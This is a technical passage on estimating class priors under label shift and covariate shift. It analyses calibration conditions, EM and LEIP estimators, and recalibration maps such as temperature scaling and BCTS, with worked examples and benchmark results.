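The six-input example mentioned earlier, which Garg and colleagues use to show that class-wise calibration is insufficient, illustrates how small that error can be. The inputs are equally common in the source:

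| Input | Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| 5 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.0, 0.2) |
| 6 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

The probability for class 3 is always right. In each row, the classifier shifts 0.1 of probability between classes 1 and 2, and the direction alternates, so the errors cancel in every class-wise check. The source priors are one third each, and the target priors are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, so the true weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

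To test the requirement, we need the true and predicted frequency ratios for each input. At the true weights, the predicted ratio is $0.3 + 2.1f_1$, which is 0.51 for inputs 1 and 2, 0.72 for inputs 3 and 4, and 1.77 for inputs 5 and 6. The true ratio is 0.21 higher or lower, depending on the direction of the error. The three averages are then

| Class | Average at the true weights | Required |
|---|---|---|
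| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.333 |

Class 1 passes exactly because the two inputs in each pair have the same $f_1$ and the same predicted ratio but opposite errors, which cancel. Classes 2 and 3 fail, so the true weights do not maximise the likelihood, and more data can't fix the estimate.

Garg and colleagues reach the same conclusion by solving for the maximum numerically, but the weights they print are wrong. They give 2.506, 0.241 and 0.253, at which the three averages are 0.331, 0.340 and 0.355 instead of one third each. Solving the equations again gives 2.406, 0.253 and 0.340. A misplaced decimal point seems to have caused the error. The printed 0.240644 has the same digits as the correct first weight, 2.40644, and the printed 0.253463 is the correct second weight. The printed 2.506 is 3 minus those two printed numbers.

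The correct solution gives estimated priors of 0.802, 0.084 and 0.113. The example therefore shows that the estimator is inconsistent, but the largest error is only about 1.5 percentage points after a severe shift. This classifier satisfies the matrix condition, and its errors cancel even in products of two predicted probabilities, so it is degree-3 calibrated. The estimation error therefore shrinks with the cube of the shift. Halving the shift, so that the true priors are 0.567, 0.217 and 0.217, reduces the error for class 2 to about 0.2 percentage points.

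The three-group classifier was off by 25 points. Its calibration error, the typical distance between predicted and actual frequencies, is 0.28, compared with 0.14 for the six-input classifier. Doubling the calibration error can't explain a sixteenfold difference in the estimate. It matters more whether the errors line up with the predictions in the way that the shift exposes.

### Every shift

People who estimate priors don't know the shift in advance, so they might want a classifier that works for any shift. Canonical calibration is sufficient, since the class frequencies given an output then equal the output, and the fraction in the requirement is always 1. Canonical calibration is also necessary. Garg and colleagues show this only for two-class classifiers that depend on the sign of the input, but the requirement lets us prove it in general.

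Let $e_y$ be the actual frequency of class $y$ among inputs with a given output, minus the predicted probability $f_y$. Suppose the requirement holds for all weights near 1. Without a shift, it says that each $e_i$ averages to zero. Subtracting that case from the others leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[f_i\,\frac{e^\top w}{f^\top w}\right] = 0.$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change this expression, so we can write $w = 1 + v$ for any small vector $v$. The errors sum to zero, so $e^\top w = e^\top v$, and the denominator is $1 + f^\top v$. Expanding the fraction in powers of $v$ shows that

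$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f_i\,(e^\top v)(f^\top v)^m\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ v \text{ and } m \ge 0.$$

Apart from a constant, $(e^\top v)(f^\top v)^m$ is the derivative of $(f^\top v)^{m+1}$ in the direction $e$. Sums of such powers produce every polynomial, so for any polynomial $\psi$ of the outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f_i\,e^\top\nabla\psi(f)\big] = 0, \qquad \text{and, summing over } i, \qquad \mathbb{E}_s\big[e^\top\nabla\psi(f)\big] = 0.$$

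Now apply the second equation to the polynomial $f_i\psi$. By the product rule,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[e_i\,\psi(f)] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[f_i\,e^\top\nabla\psi(f)\big] = 0.$$

The second term is zero by the first equation, so the average of $e_i$ times any polynomial in the outputs is zero. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function here, so $e_i$ must be zero for almost every output, which means the classifier is canonically calibrated.

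The proof uses only weights close to 1, so canonical calibration is necessary even if the estimates have to be exactly right only for all small shifts. A weaker form of calibration can be enough only if we know something about the shift or tolerate some error.

### One class against the rest

Class-wise calibration is enough if we know that the shift keeps all classes but one in the same proportions to each other, and we treat the problem as that one class against the rest. An outbreak of one disease, for example, may leave the other diseases as common relative to each other as before.

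Let class 1 be the one that changes. We keep its probability $f_1$ and merge the others into a single class with probability $1 - f_1$. Because the other classes keep the same proportions relative to each other, the distribution of inputs in the merged class stays the same, so the merged problem is still a label shift. With two classes, calibration of $f_1$ is canonical calibration. The consistency result for canonical calibration therefore applies, as long as $f_1$ isn't constant.

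The six-input example is a shift of this kind, since classes 2 and 3 remain equally common. Maximum likelihood on the merged problem estimates the prior of class 1 as exactly 0.80, and dividing the rest in the source proportions gives 0.10 for each of the others. In the three-group example, merging classes 1 and 2 gives the correct priors, 0 for class 3 and 0.50 for each of the others. Ordinary maximum likelihood gave the wrong priors on the same data because it could also change the balance between the two merged classes. The requirement for those classes involves products such as $f_2e_1$, which class-wise calibration doesn't control.

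Merging the other classes is harmful if their proportions relative to each other change. Consider a classifier with three equally common outputs, (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each matching the true class probabilities for the inputs that receive it. Suppose class 3 disappears and class 2 takes over its share, so the priors become 0.33, 0.67 and 0. Ordinary maximum likelihood recovers these priors because the classifier is canonically calibrated. Merging classes 2 and 3 gives an estimate of 0.71 for class 1 instead of 0.33. Merging assumes that half of the combined class still belongs to class 3, which the classifier never confuses with class 1, so many of the additional class 2 inputs are attributed to class 1.

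The same approach works when a group of classes grows or shrinks together, but the sum of the group's probabilities must be calibrated. Class-wise calibration doesn't ensure this for groups of two or more classes, except when the group contains all classes but one. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose probabilities for cats and for dogs are each calibrated, but whose total probability for "cat or dog" may be far off. They propose projected smooth calibration, which requires the total for every group of classes to be close to calibrated. For a fixed tolerance, their algorithm can check this in time polynomial in the number of classes.

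### A bound for class-wise calibration

Lecestre approaches class-wise calibration, under the name marginal calibration, by bounding the error. If the classifier is class-wise calibrated and its outputs distinguish the classes, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\xi}$,

$$C\,\|\hat\pi-\pi\|_1^2 \le \mathbb{E}_s\big|(\eta(x)-f(x))^\top w\big| + \frac{k\log(n_t/k)+\xi}{n_t}.$$

The last term is the same sampling error as in the earlier bounds. The first term is the average gap between the true and predicted frequency ratios, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. This gap is 0.21 in the six-input example.

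This bound improves on the one for uncalibrated classifiers in two ways. Class-wise calibration removes the separate penalty for average predictions that don't match the source priors. Errors in different classes can also offset each other within an input, so only errors that affect the predicted ratio count. Lecestre comments that marginal calibration still doesn't seem to be enough for consistency, and the two counterexamples above confirm this.

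The proof uses class-wise calibration only to show that the average predictions equal the source priors. The bound therefore holds for any mean-calibrated classifier whose outputs distinguish the classes, and it can't show what class-wise calibration adds. A positive first term also doesn't mean that the estimate is wrong, since the calibrated sign classifier has one too.

### Does correcting labels need less calibration?

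*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* tries to avoid the need for accurate probabilities by using them only to choose labels. Its algorithm, LEIP, works in three stages:

1. It selects the target inputs with the highest confidence and counts their predicted labels. The class shares among these labels are the first estimate of the priors.
2. It goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident. For each one, it applies the Bayes update with the current priors, takes the most probable class as the label, adds that label to the count and recalculates the priors.
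3. It updates all the inputs, including the confident ones, with the resulting priors, and counts the most probable classes again. The shares in this final count are the estimate.

The classifier's lowest recall determines how many inputs LEIP selects in the first stage. This recall is the smallest share of any class that the classifier labels correctly on held-out source data. If it is 84%, LEIP selects the 84% of target inputs on which the classifier is most confident.

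The paper argues that LEIP needs only "top label calibration in changing prior" because it never averages probabilities. This condition requires the classifier and the true posterior to agree on the most probable class after the Bayes update. For one set of priors, it is much weaker than requiring correct probabilities, because a classifier can assign the wrong probabilities to every input as long as it never puts an input on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

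The paper concedes that to meet this condition for all possible priors, the classifier must be completely calibrated, meaning that it equals the true posterior. If the new priors give almost all the weight to two classes, the most probable class depends on whether the ratio of their probabilities is above a threshold, which changes with the priors. The classifier and the true posterior can agree at every threshold only if their ratios are equal. LEIP therefore needs more from the classifier than maximum likelihood does to guarantee success under every shift. The paper says that the weaker condition holds for most priors that arise in practice, but gives no proof.

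A more serious problem is that correct labels don't guarantee a correct count. The paper doesn't prove that LEIP's estimates converge to the true priors, and the running example shows that in general they don't. Here the classifier outputs the exact posterior for the two normal distributions, using the full value of $x$, so it satisfies every notion of calibration. The source is evenly split between the two classes, and class 0 makes up 80% of an unlimited target sample.

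The lowest recall is 84.1%, so LEIP selects the most confident 84.1% of inputs, which are those more than about 0.33 from zero. According to the paper, almost all the labels in this first group should be correct, but here only 89% are. Of these inputs, 73% have the label 0. In the second stage, every remaining input also gets the label 0, which raises the estimated prior to 0.78. Updating with that prior moves the decision boundary from 0 to −0.62, and 83% of the target lies above it, so LEIP's estimate is 0.83.

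Using the true prior in LEIP's last stage would make the result worse. The boundary would be at −0.69 and the count would be 0.84, because 7.6% of the target would be assigned to class 1 but have the label 0, while only 3.6% would be assigned to class 0 but have the label 1. The Bayes update minimises total mistakes by assigning most ambiguous inputs to the more common class, so the two kinds of mistake don't balance. LEIP's actual result is closer to 0.80 only because its intermediate estimate of 0.78 is too low, which offsets part of the bias. Averaging the updated probabilities, as EM does, would give exactly 0.80 at the true prior.

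With less informative outputs, LEIP may correct nothing. If the input is only the sign of $x$, the calibrated sign classifier outputs the exact posterior. But an input with a negative sign remains more likely to belong to class 1 after the update, so no labels change and LEIP returns 0.70, the same estimate as simple counting. Maximum likelihood returns 0.80 from the same outputs.

The bias is small when the classifier rarely makes mistakes, and the paper assumes a fairly accurate classifier that is highly confident about most inputs. If the means of the two normal distributions were 2 and −2, the classifier would be right 97.7% of the time on the source, and the count after an update with the true prior would be 0.802. This may be why LEIP can beat maximum likelihood in the paper's image-classification tests, where sampling error and leftover miscalibration could easily outweigh such a small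 bias.

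## Does bias-corrected recalibration supply what is missing?

Recalibration uses held-out labelled source examples to fit a map from a classifier's outputs to new probabilities. One such map, bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), has few parameters, so it can enforce only a few conditions, which we can derive from the fitting loss. Researchers still often treat BCTS as a stand-in for the canonical calibration that maximum likelihood needs.

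### Four maps and what they enforce

A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Let $\ell_y(x)$ be the logit for class $y$. If a classifier returns only probabilities, $\log f_y(x)$ can take its place. Each map replaces $\ell_y$ with a new logit $u_y$ and returns

$$g_y(x) = \frac{e^{u_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{u_j(x)}}.$$

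| Map | New logit $u_y$ | Parameters for $k$ classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\ell_y/T$ | $1$ | 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling | $a_y\ell_y$ | $k$ | 100 |
| BCTS | $\ell_y/T + b_y$ | $k+1$ | 101 |
| Vector scaling | $a_y\ell_y + b_y$ | $2k$ | 200 |

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes all predictions less confident, while a bias $b_y$ makes class $y$ more or less probable for every input. Adding the same number to every bias leaves the predictions unchanged, so one bias is redundant. Alexandari and colleagues introduced BCTS and no-bias vector scaling to learn which part of vector scaling matters for estimating priors. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, the 1999 method that fits a straight line to the log-odds.

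All four maps are usually fitted by minimising the log loss, which for an example of class $Y$ is

$$-\log g_Y(x) = -u_Y(x) + \log\sum_j e^{u_j(x)}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $u_y$ is $g_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[Y=y]$. This is minus the residual $r_y = \mathbf{1}[Y=y] - g_y(x)$, the same quantity that appears in the common form of the calibration conditions. The chain rule gives the slope for each parameter, and at the minimum every slope averages to zero over the fitting sample:

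- Each bias $b_y$ makes the average of $r_y$ zero.
- The temperature makes the average of $\sum_y r_y\ell_y$ zero.
- Each scale $a_y$ makes the average of $r_y\ell_y$ zero.

The first condition is mean calibration. After BCTS or vector scaling, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the fitting sample. Temperature scaling and no-bias vector scaling don't guarantee this.

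The temperature's condition is a single equation summed over all the classes. Under temperature scaling, $\ell_y/T$ equals $\log g_y$ plus a number that is the same for every class, and that number drops out because the residuals sum to zero. What remains is

$$\text{average of } \log g_Y(x) = \text{average of } \sum_y g_y(x)\log g_y(x).$$

The left side is the average log probability of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the recalibrated probabilities were correct. The same equation holds for BCTS, because its biases also drop out. Temperature scaling therefore corrects overall overconfidence, but it can still assign too much probability to one class if it assigns too little to another.

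In the running example, where an overconfident sign classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95, a single temperature of about 1.77 is enough to bring both outputs back to the true 0.841 and 0.159. Suppose instead that the classifier's log-odds for class 0 are too high by 1 for every input. It then outputs 0.935 for a positive sign and 0.339 for a negative one, which average 0.637, although class 0 is only half of the source. The best temperature, 1.25, changes the outputs to 0.894 and 0.369, but their average is still 0.632. BCTS subtracts the 1 and restores both probabilities exactly.

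### What the maps leave uncorrected

None of these maps guarantees canonical calibration, and none of them changes the large family of classifiers that are class-wise but not canonically calibrated. If a classifier is class-wise calibrated, its residual for class $y$ averages to zero after multiplication by any function of $f_y$, including 1 and $\log f_y$. With log probabilities as the logits, the classifier therefore already meets every condition above. Since the log loss is convex in these parameters, the classifier is already at the minimum, and even with unlimited labelled data, fitting returns a temperature of 1, scales of 1 and no biases.

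With the three-group classifier from the previous section, for example, maximum likelihood would still estimate the same wrong priors after any of the four recalibrations.

BCTS enforces mean calibration, which is enough when there is no shift, but it has no parameters to enforce the matrix condition for small shifts. Its success in experiments must come from the kind of errors that trained networks tend to make.

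### The experiments of 2020

Alexandari and colleagues tested the maps on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and photographs of retinas that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease from 0 (healthy) to 4. For the first three datasets, they held out 10,000 training images to recalibrate and to measure confusion matrices.

They simulated label shift by drawing target priors from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, and resampling the test images to match. A few classes make up most of the target when the Dirichlet parameter is 0.1, while all the classes stay fairly common when it is 10. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained ten networks and ran ten trials per network, each with new labelled and target samples of the same size $n$. In the retina data, 73% of the images were healthy, and they changed this share to 50% or 90%.

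The table gives the median squared error of the estimated class weights, averaged over classes. The results use $n = 8{,}000$ for CIFAR-10, $n = 10{,}000$ for CIFAR-100, and 1,500 labelled images for the retina images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, parameter 0.1 | CIFAR-10, parameter 10 | CIFAR-100, parameter 0.1 | CIFAR-100, parameter 10 | Retinas, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.0080 | 0.0006 | 1.716 | 0.363 | 0.057 |
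| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0006 | 0.305 | 0.139 | 0.053 |
| EM, no-bias vector scaling | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 0.010 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Soft RLLS, uncalibrated | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.288 | 0.101 | 0.024 |
| Soft RLLS, BCTS | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.236 | 0.073 | 0.022 |

Under severe shift on CIFAR-10, BCTS reduced the typical error in a weight from about 0.09 to about 0.015. EM was far worse than RLLS, the regularised confusion-matrix method, without recalibration, but BCTS brought EM's squared error down to about a quarter of that of RLLS. RLLS gained little from recalibration, as expected, since it doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

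Temperature scaling hardly helped on CIFAR-10, although it reduced the expected calibration error, here the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.7 to 1.0 percentage points. With BCTS, the error was only slightly lower, at 0.9 points. The methods differed in how closely their average predictions matched the true class shares. On new source data, Alexandari and colleagues found significantly larger discrepancies after temperature scaling or no-bias vector scaling than after the two maps with biases.

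The bias terms do not account for all of these results, however. No-bias vector scaling achieved most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, but on the retina images, when 90% were healthy, it made EM worse than no recalibration. When the healthy share fell to 50%, EM without recalibration already had a much lower squared error than uncalibrated RLLS (0.197 compared with 0.411), and BCTS lowered it only to 0.195.

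RLLS beat EM in some of the comparisons on CIFAR-100 under mild shift. With a Dirichlet parameter of 10 and BCTS for both methods, RLLS's error fell from 0.109 to 0.073 as $n$ grew from 7,000 to 10,000, while EM's fell only from 0.092 to 0.088. This is probably because RLLS pulls its estimates towards no shift, which helps when the shift is small. The unregularised soft confusion-matrix method still had a higher error than EM at $n = 10,000$, at 0.097. EM's small improvement also suggests that some miscalibration remained after BCTS, since more target data doesn't reduce that part of the error.

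A later experiment on CIFAR-100 gave a different result because 90 of the 100 classes were missing from the target data. Wen, Betken and Hang (2024), in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*, drew priors for the other ten classes from a Dirichlet distribution and used BCTS throughout. A Dirichlet parameter of 10 gives a mild shift only if every class can appear, and here the median squared error at that setting was 0.153 for EM and 0.499 for RLLS.

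Wen and colleagues' own method starts from the previous section's equations for the maximum of the likelihood and finds the weights that minimise the squared differences between the two sides. With a parameter of 0.1, its error was 0.109, compared with 0.231 for EM. The method aims for equality in every class, whereas maximum likelihood requires only an inequality for a class whose estimated weight is zero. With 90 missing classes, those extra equations may explain the improvement.

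### Average predictions or label frequencies?

EM divides by the source priors in every round, so it needs them as an input. Alexandari and colleagues estimate them by averaging the recalibrated classifier's predictions on the held-out source data, instead of using the more obvious class frequencies among labelled source examples.

Their justification is a lemma about the case without a shift. With enough data, EM then returns the source priors it started from if and only if they equal the classifier's average predictions. EM's first update always gives the average prediction on the target, which without a shift is also the average on the source. If the source priors differ from that average, EM moves away from them and estimates a shift that didn't happen.

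The choice between average predictions and label frequencies mattered greatly on the retina images. Alexandari and colleagues measured how much the classifier's accuracy changed after a Bayes update with the estimated weights. With temperature scaling, 1,500 labelled images and a target that was 50% healthy, average predictions raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while label frequencies lowered it by 65 points. With BCTS, both raised it by 4.6 points, because the bias terms make the average predictions equal the label frequencies on the fitting sample.

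The lemma covers only the case without a shift. For the sign classifier whose log-odds are too high by 1, maximum likelihood with unlimited data gives these weights for classes 0 and 1:

| Recalibration | Source priors | No shift (true weights 1 and 1) | Class 0 at 80% (true weights 1.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Label frequencies | 1.98 and 0.02 | 2.00 and 0.00 |
| None | Average predictions | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.50 and 0.12 |
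| Temperature scaling | Label frequencies | 2.00 and 0.00 | 2.00 and 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | Average predictions | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.57 and 0.01 |
| BCTS | Either | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.60 and 0.40 |

When EM uses label frequencies, it estimates that nearly all examples belong to class 0 even without a shift. Using average predictions prevents this, but once class 0 makes up 80% of the target, the weight of class 1 is still far too low.

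EM can also return the wrong class priors even when its weights are right. With no shift and no recalibration, EM with average predictions stays at its starting prior of 0.637 for class 0. Multiplying the weights by the label frequencies gives the correct prior of 0.50.

Average predictions are also useful when no label frequencies exist. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studies language-model classifiers that choose among user-supplied options without any training on the task. Such a model has no training prior, so the paper uses the model's average prediction on unlabelled source examples instead.

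They point out that matching the average doesn't make the individual probabilities right, so EM is still inconsistent if the model is miscalibrated. When they distorted the probabilities in a simulation, the estimates got worse as calibration did, especially when the probabilities were underconfident. But using average predictions in place of the true source priors worked at least as well.

Average predictions match the class shares more closely on some tasks than on others. Iqbal and colleagues measured the gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across classes. For untrained models, this distance was at most 0.033 on a dataset of user requests but ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 on financial sentiment.

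### When the map has the right form

In the running example, adding just 1 to the classifier's log-odds moved the maximum likelihood estimate of the prior from 0.80 to 1.00. Igiraneza and colleagues also added a constant to a two-class classifier's log-odds in a simulation. EM kept its accuracy there, even as several methods that need no calibration got worse, but the running example shows that maximum likelihood doesn't always tolerate this kind of miscalibration.

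The difference is that Igiraneza and colleagues applied vector scaling before running EM. With two classes, vector scaling can subtract any constant from the log-odds, so it can undo exactly the distortion they introduced. It also made the average predictions, which they used as source priors, match the label frequencies. The simulation shows that a suitable recalibration map removes a constant bias, but it doesn't show how maximum likelihood would perform without the map, or with a distortion the map can't undo.

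### A 2026 rerun

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, which introduced the label-correcting method LEIP, also contains a new test of the same four maps. The 2026 paper used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network with 256 hidden units on MNIST, with 50 random targets for each Dirichlet parameter. These are the average squared errors of the weights, in thousandths, for a parameter of 0.1 and the largest labelled samples (4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for MNIST):

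| Recalibration | CIFAR-10: EM | LEIP | RLLS | MNIST: EM | LEIP | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 9.41 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 2.29 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.04 | 5.39 | 2.70 | 3.74 | 3.79 | 2.52 |
| No-bias vector scaling | 3.07 | 2.93 | 2.74 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2.74 |
| BCTS | 2.81 | 2.39 | 2.78 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Vector scaling | 1.03 | 0.96 | 2.81 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 2.71 |

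Under this severe shift, the maps rank much as they did in 2020. EM improves greatly with the two maps that have bias terms, and temperature scaling is not enough. But with BCTS on CIFAR-10, EM only matches RLLS rather than clearly beating it, possibly because these figures are means rather than medians, so a few bad trials can raise them considerably.

With BCTS or vector scaling, LEIP had a lower error than EM in all 36 comparisons, despite the bias in its count. The comparisons covered both datasets, three sizes of shift and three sizes of labelled sample.

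These results used average predictions as the source distribution. An appendix to the 2026 paper reports the same tests with label counts, which worked better, contrary to what Alexandari and colleagues found. In the settings from the table, switching to label counts reduced EM's error without recalibration from 10.4 to 8.65 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.20 to 0.30 on MNIST. With temperature scaling, the error fell from 6.04 to 2.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.74 to 0.43 on MNIST.

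The results were mixed for no-bias vector scaling and almost unchanged for BCTS and vector scaling, again because the biases make the two choices agree. One BCTS row for CIFAR-10 did change, but so did the RLLS results in that row, which shouldn't depend on the choice, so the change probably comes from different runs or a copying error.

With label counts, these tests no longer give much support for BCTS. EM with BCTS did worse than EM with temperature scaling in all nine CIFAR-10 settings, and worse than EM without recalibration in all nine MNIST settings. Vector scaling remained clearly best only on CIFAR-10 under severe shift with at least 2,500 labelled images.

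The two papers may not have changed the same thing, however. Alexandari and colleagues used average predictions both inside EM and when dividing the estimated priors to get weights. The 2026 paper describes its change only as a different denominator in that division, and it defines the source distribution in the Bayes update as the label distribution. If EM used label frequencies throughout, the weights in the main results came from dividing by a different source prior from the one used for the estimate, and the change in the appendix only removed that inconsistency.

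The datasets also differ. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have nearly equal numbers of images in each class, so average predictions are likely to be close to the label frequencies already. The retina classifier was far more biased after temperature scaling, and using label frequencies as the source priors worked extremely badly there. Either way, the update and the division must use the same source priors.

These image tests are all small by current standards. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, MNIST images are 28, and no test has more than 100 classes. The tests are better evidence of how the maps compare than of the error to expect from a large modern model.

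### Too few labels

Recalibration meets its conditions only on the sample used to fit it, and noise in that sample affects the recalibrated probabilities. If we fit BCTS to the sign classifier using 500 labelled source examples, the recalibrated classifier's average prediction on the whole source will typically miss the true prior by about 1.6 percentage points. When the classifier was already nearly calibrated and the shift is small, this noise can do more harm than the original calibration errors.

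That seems to have happened in the 2026 tests. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a Dirichlet parameter of 10, EM's error was 3.01 thousandths without recalibration and between 3.86 and 4.25 with the four maps. Counting predicted labels gave an error of 1.41, although its weights used label counts as the denominator. With 2,500 labelled images, EM with BCTS had an error of 1.15, slightly lower than counting's 1.30.

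The number of parameters in the recalibration method matters too. On MNIST with only 500 labelled images and a parameter of 0.1, EM's error was 1.40 with BCTS and 4.52 with vector scaling. With 1,500 images, the errors were almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.32. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, likewise describes vector scaling as more flexible than temperature scaling but more prone to overfitting.

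### More flexible maps

Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones:

$$u_y = \sum_j A_{yj}\,\ell_j + b_y.$$

Fitting matrix scaling makes the average of $r_y\ell_j$ zero for every pair of classes, so it can correct errors that depend on how the classifier divides probability among the other classes. It can repair the three-group classifier, which the four simpler maps left unchanged, by mapping the classifier's three predictions as close as we like to the three true distributions. Maximum likelihood then recovers the true priors.

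*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is enough. If the logits within each class follow a normal distribution, the log probability of a class given the logits is a quadratic function of them. When all the classes have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic part is the same for every class and drops out, so matrix scaling can achieve canonical calibration. When the covariances differ, the recalibration map needs quadratic terms, even with two classes, where BCTS can fit only a straight line to the log-odds.

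Dirichlet calibration, which Meelis Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, leads to the same formula from a different assumption, that the predicted probability vectors within each class follow a Dirichlet distribution. Under this assumption, the log probability of each class is linear in the logs of the predicted probabilities, which is matrix scaling with log probabilities as the logits.

Neither matrix scaling nor a quadratic map guarantees canonical calibration when these assumptions fail. In the six-input example from the previous section, the errors cancel when multiplied by any log probability or by the product of any two log probabilities. Fitting either map would therefore leave that classifier and its small error in the estimated priors unchanged.

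The main practical difficulty is the number of parameters:

| Map | Parameters for $k$ classes | For 10 classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix scaling | $k^2+k$ | 110 | 10,100 |
| Quadratic map | $k^3+k^2+k$ | 1,110 | 1,010,100 |

Earlier studies had found that matrix scaling without regularisation could overfit drastically. Berta and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling first, then fit matrix scaling with separate penalties on the biases, the scales of individual classes and the terms that link different classes. Each penalty weakens as the labelled sample grows and strengthens with the number of parameters in its group. The map therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data, but can become a full matrix as the sample grows.

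For estimating priors, a penalty on the biases has a cost. If we add $\lambda\sum_y b_y^2$ to the average log loss, the condition for each bias becomes

$$\text{average of } g_y(x) = \text{share of class } y - 2\lambda b_y.$$

A class that needs a positive bias therefore still has an average prediction below its share of the fitting sample. The penalty reduces noise but prevents exact mean calibration, so it again matters whether one uses average predictions or label frequencies.

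Berta and colleagues report substantial gains over existing maps of this kind in log loss and Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). Those gains may well carry over to estimated priors, because Alexandari and colleagues found in their tests that log loss was a better predictor than expected calibration error of how much a recalibration method would help with label shift. But log loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and a method that lowers it may still leave errors that a particular shift would expose.

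## What if the shift is not a pure label shift?

Confusion-matrix and maximum likelihood estimation both assume label shift. Under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each class given the input does not, the right method is to average the classifier's probabilities over the target data, even though this fails under label shift. How well calibrated the classifier must be then depends on how the inputs have changed.

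### The density-ratio condition

Let $r(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ be the density ratio, which measures how much more common inputs like $x$ are in the target than in the source. Under covariate shift, weighting the source by $r$ reproduces the target, labels included, as long as every target input can also occur in the source. The target prior of class $y$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}_s[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[Y=y]]$, and the average prediction is $\mathbb{E}_s[r(x)\,f_y(x)]$. The two are equal exactly when

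$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[r(x)\,(\mathbf{1}[Y=y]-f_y(x))\big] = 0.$$

This is the common form of the calibration conditions again, with the density ratio as the test function.

The true posterior is the only classifier that meets the condition for every ratio. It meets the condition because its residual averages to zero at every input. If the target is the part of the source that falls in some region, the ratio is constant inside the region and zero outside it, so the residual must average to zero within that region. Any other classifier violates this for at least one region.

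Canonical calibration is enough if the ratio depends on the input only through the classifier's output. Otherwise the estimated prior can be badly wrong. Suppose the source has two equally large groups of patients, and 10% of the first and 50% of the second are ill. A classifier that gives everyone a 30% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated. If the second group grows to 90% of the target, the true prior becomes $0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.50$, or 46%, but the average prediction stays at 30%. The residual averages −0.20 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. These cancel on the source but not on the target, because the ratio is 0.2 for the first group and 1.8 for the second.

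Recalibration on the source would change nothing, because the classifier is already calibrated there. A classifier that outputs 10% for the first group and 50% for the second would give the right prior for any mixture of the two.

### Why there is no confusion-matrix shortcut

Label shift still holds when the inputs are replaced by a summary of them, such as a predicted label, which is why a confusion matrix is enough. The same is not always true of covariate shift. Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that a summary preserves covariate shift for all targets within the source's range only if the class probabilities given the summary equal those given the full input. A predicted label almost never meets this condition, although the true posterior does.

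A method that measures how often each predicted label is right on the source, then applies those frequencies to the labels predicted on the target, can underestimate the target prior. Tasche tests this method on two normal distributions with means 0 and 1.5 and variance 1, where 30% of the source is positive and the target inputs are centred on 2.5. The true target prior is about 0.76, but the method gives at most about 0.65, whatever threshold the classifier uses. The estimate is too low because most target inputs above the threshold lie far above it, where positives are more common than among the source inputs with the same label.

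Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, suggests estimating the density ratio, weighting each labelled source example by it, and adding up the weights for each class. This alternative doesn't use a classifier's probabilities, so it needs no calibration, but errors in the estimated ratio affect the estimated prior. An analyst can compare the result with the average prediction.

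### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A classifier doesn't need to pass for every density ratio, only for those that might occur. Given a family $C$ of plausible ratios, one can enforce the condition for all of them using labelled source data alone. With two classes, let $Y$ be 1 or 0 and let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of class 1. The classifier is multiaccurate if

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_s[c(x)\,(Y-f(x))]\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

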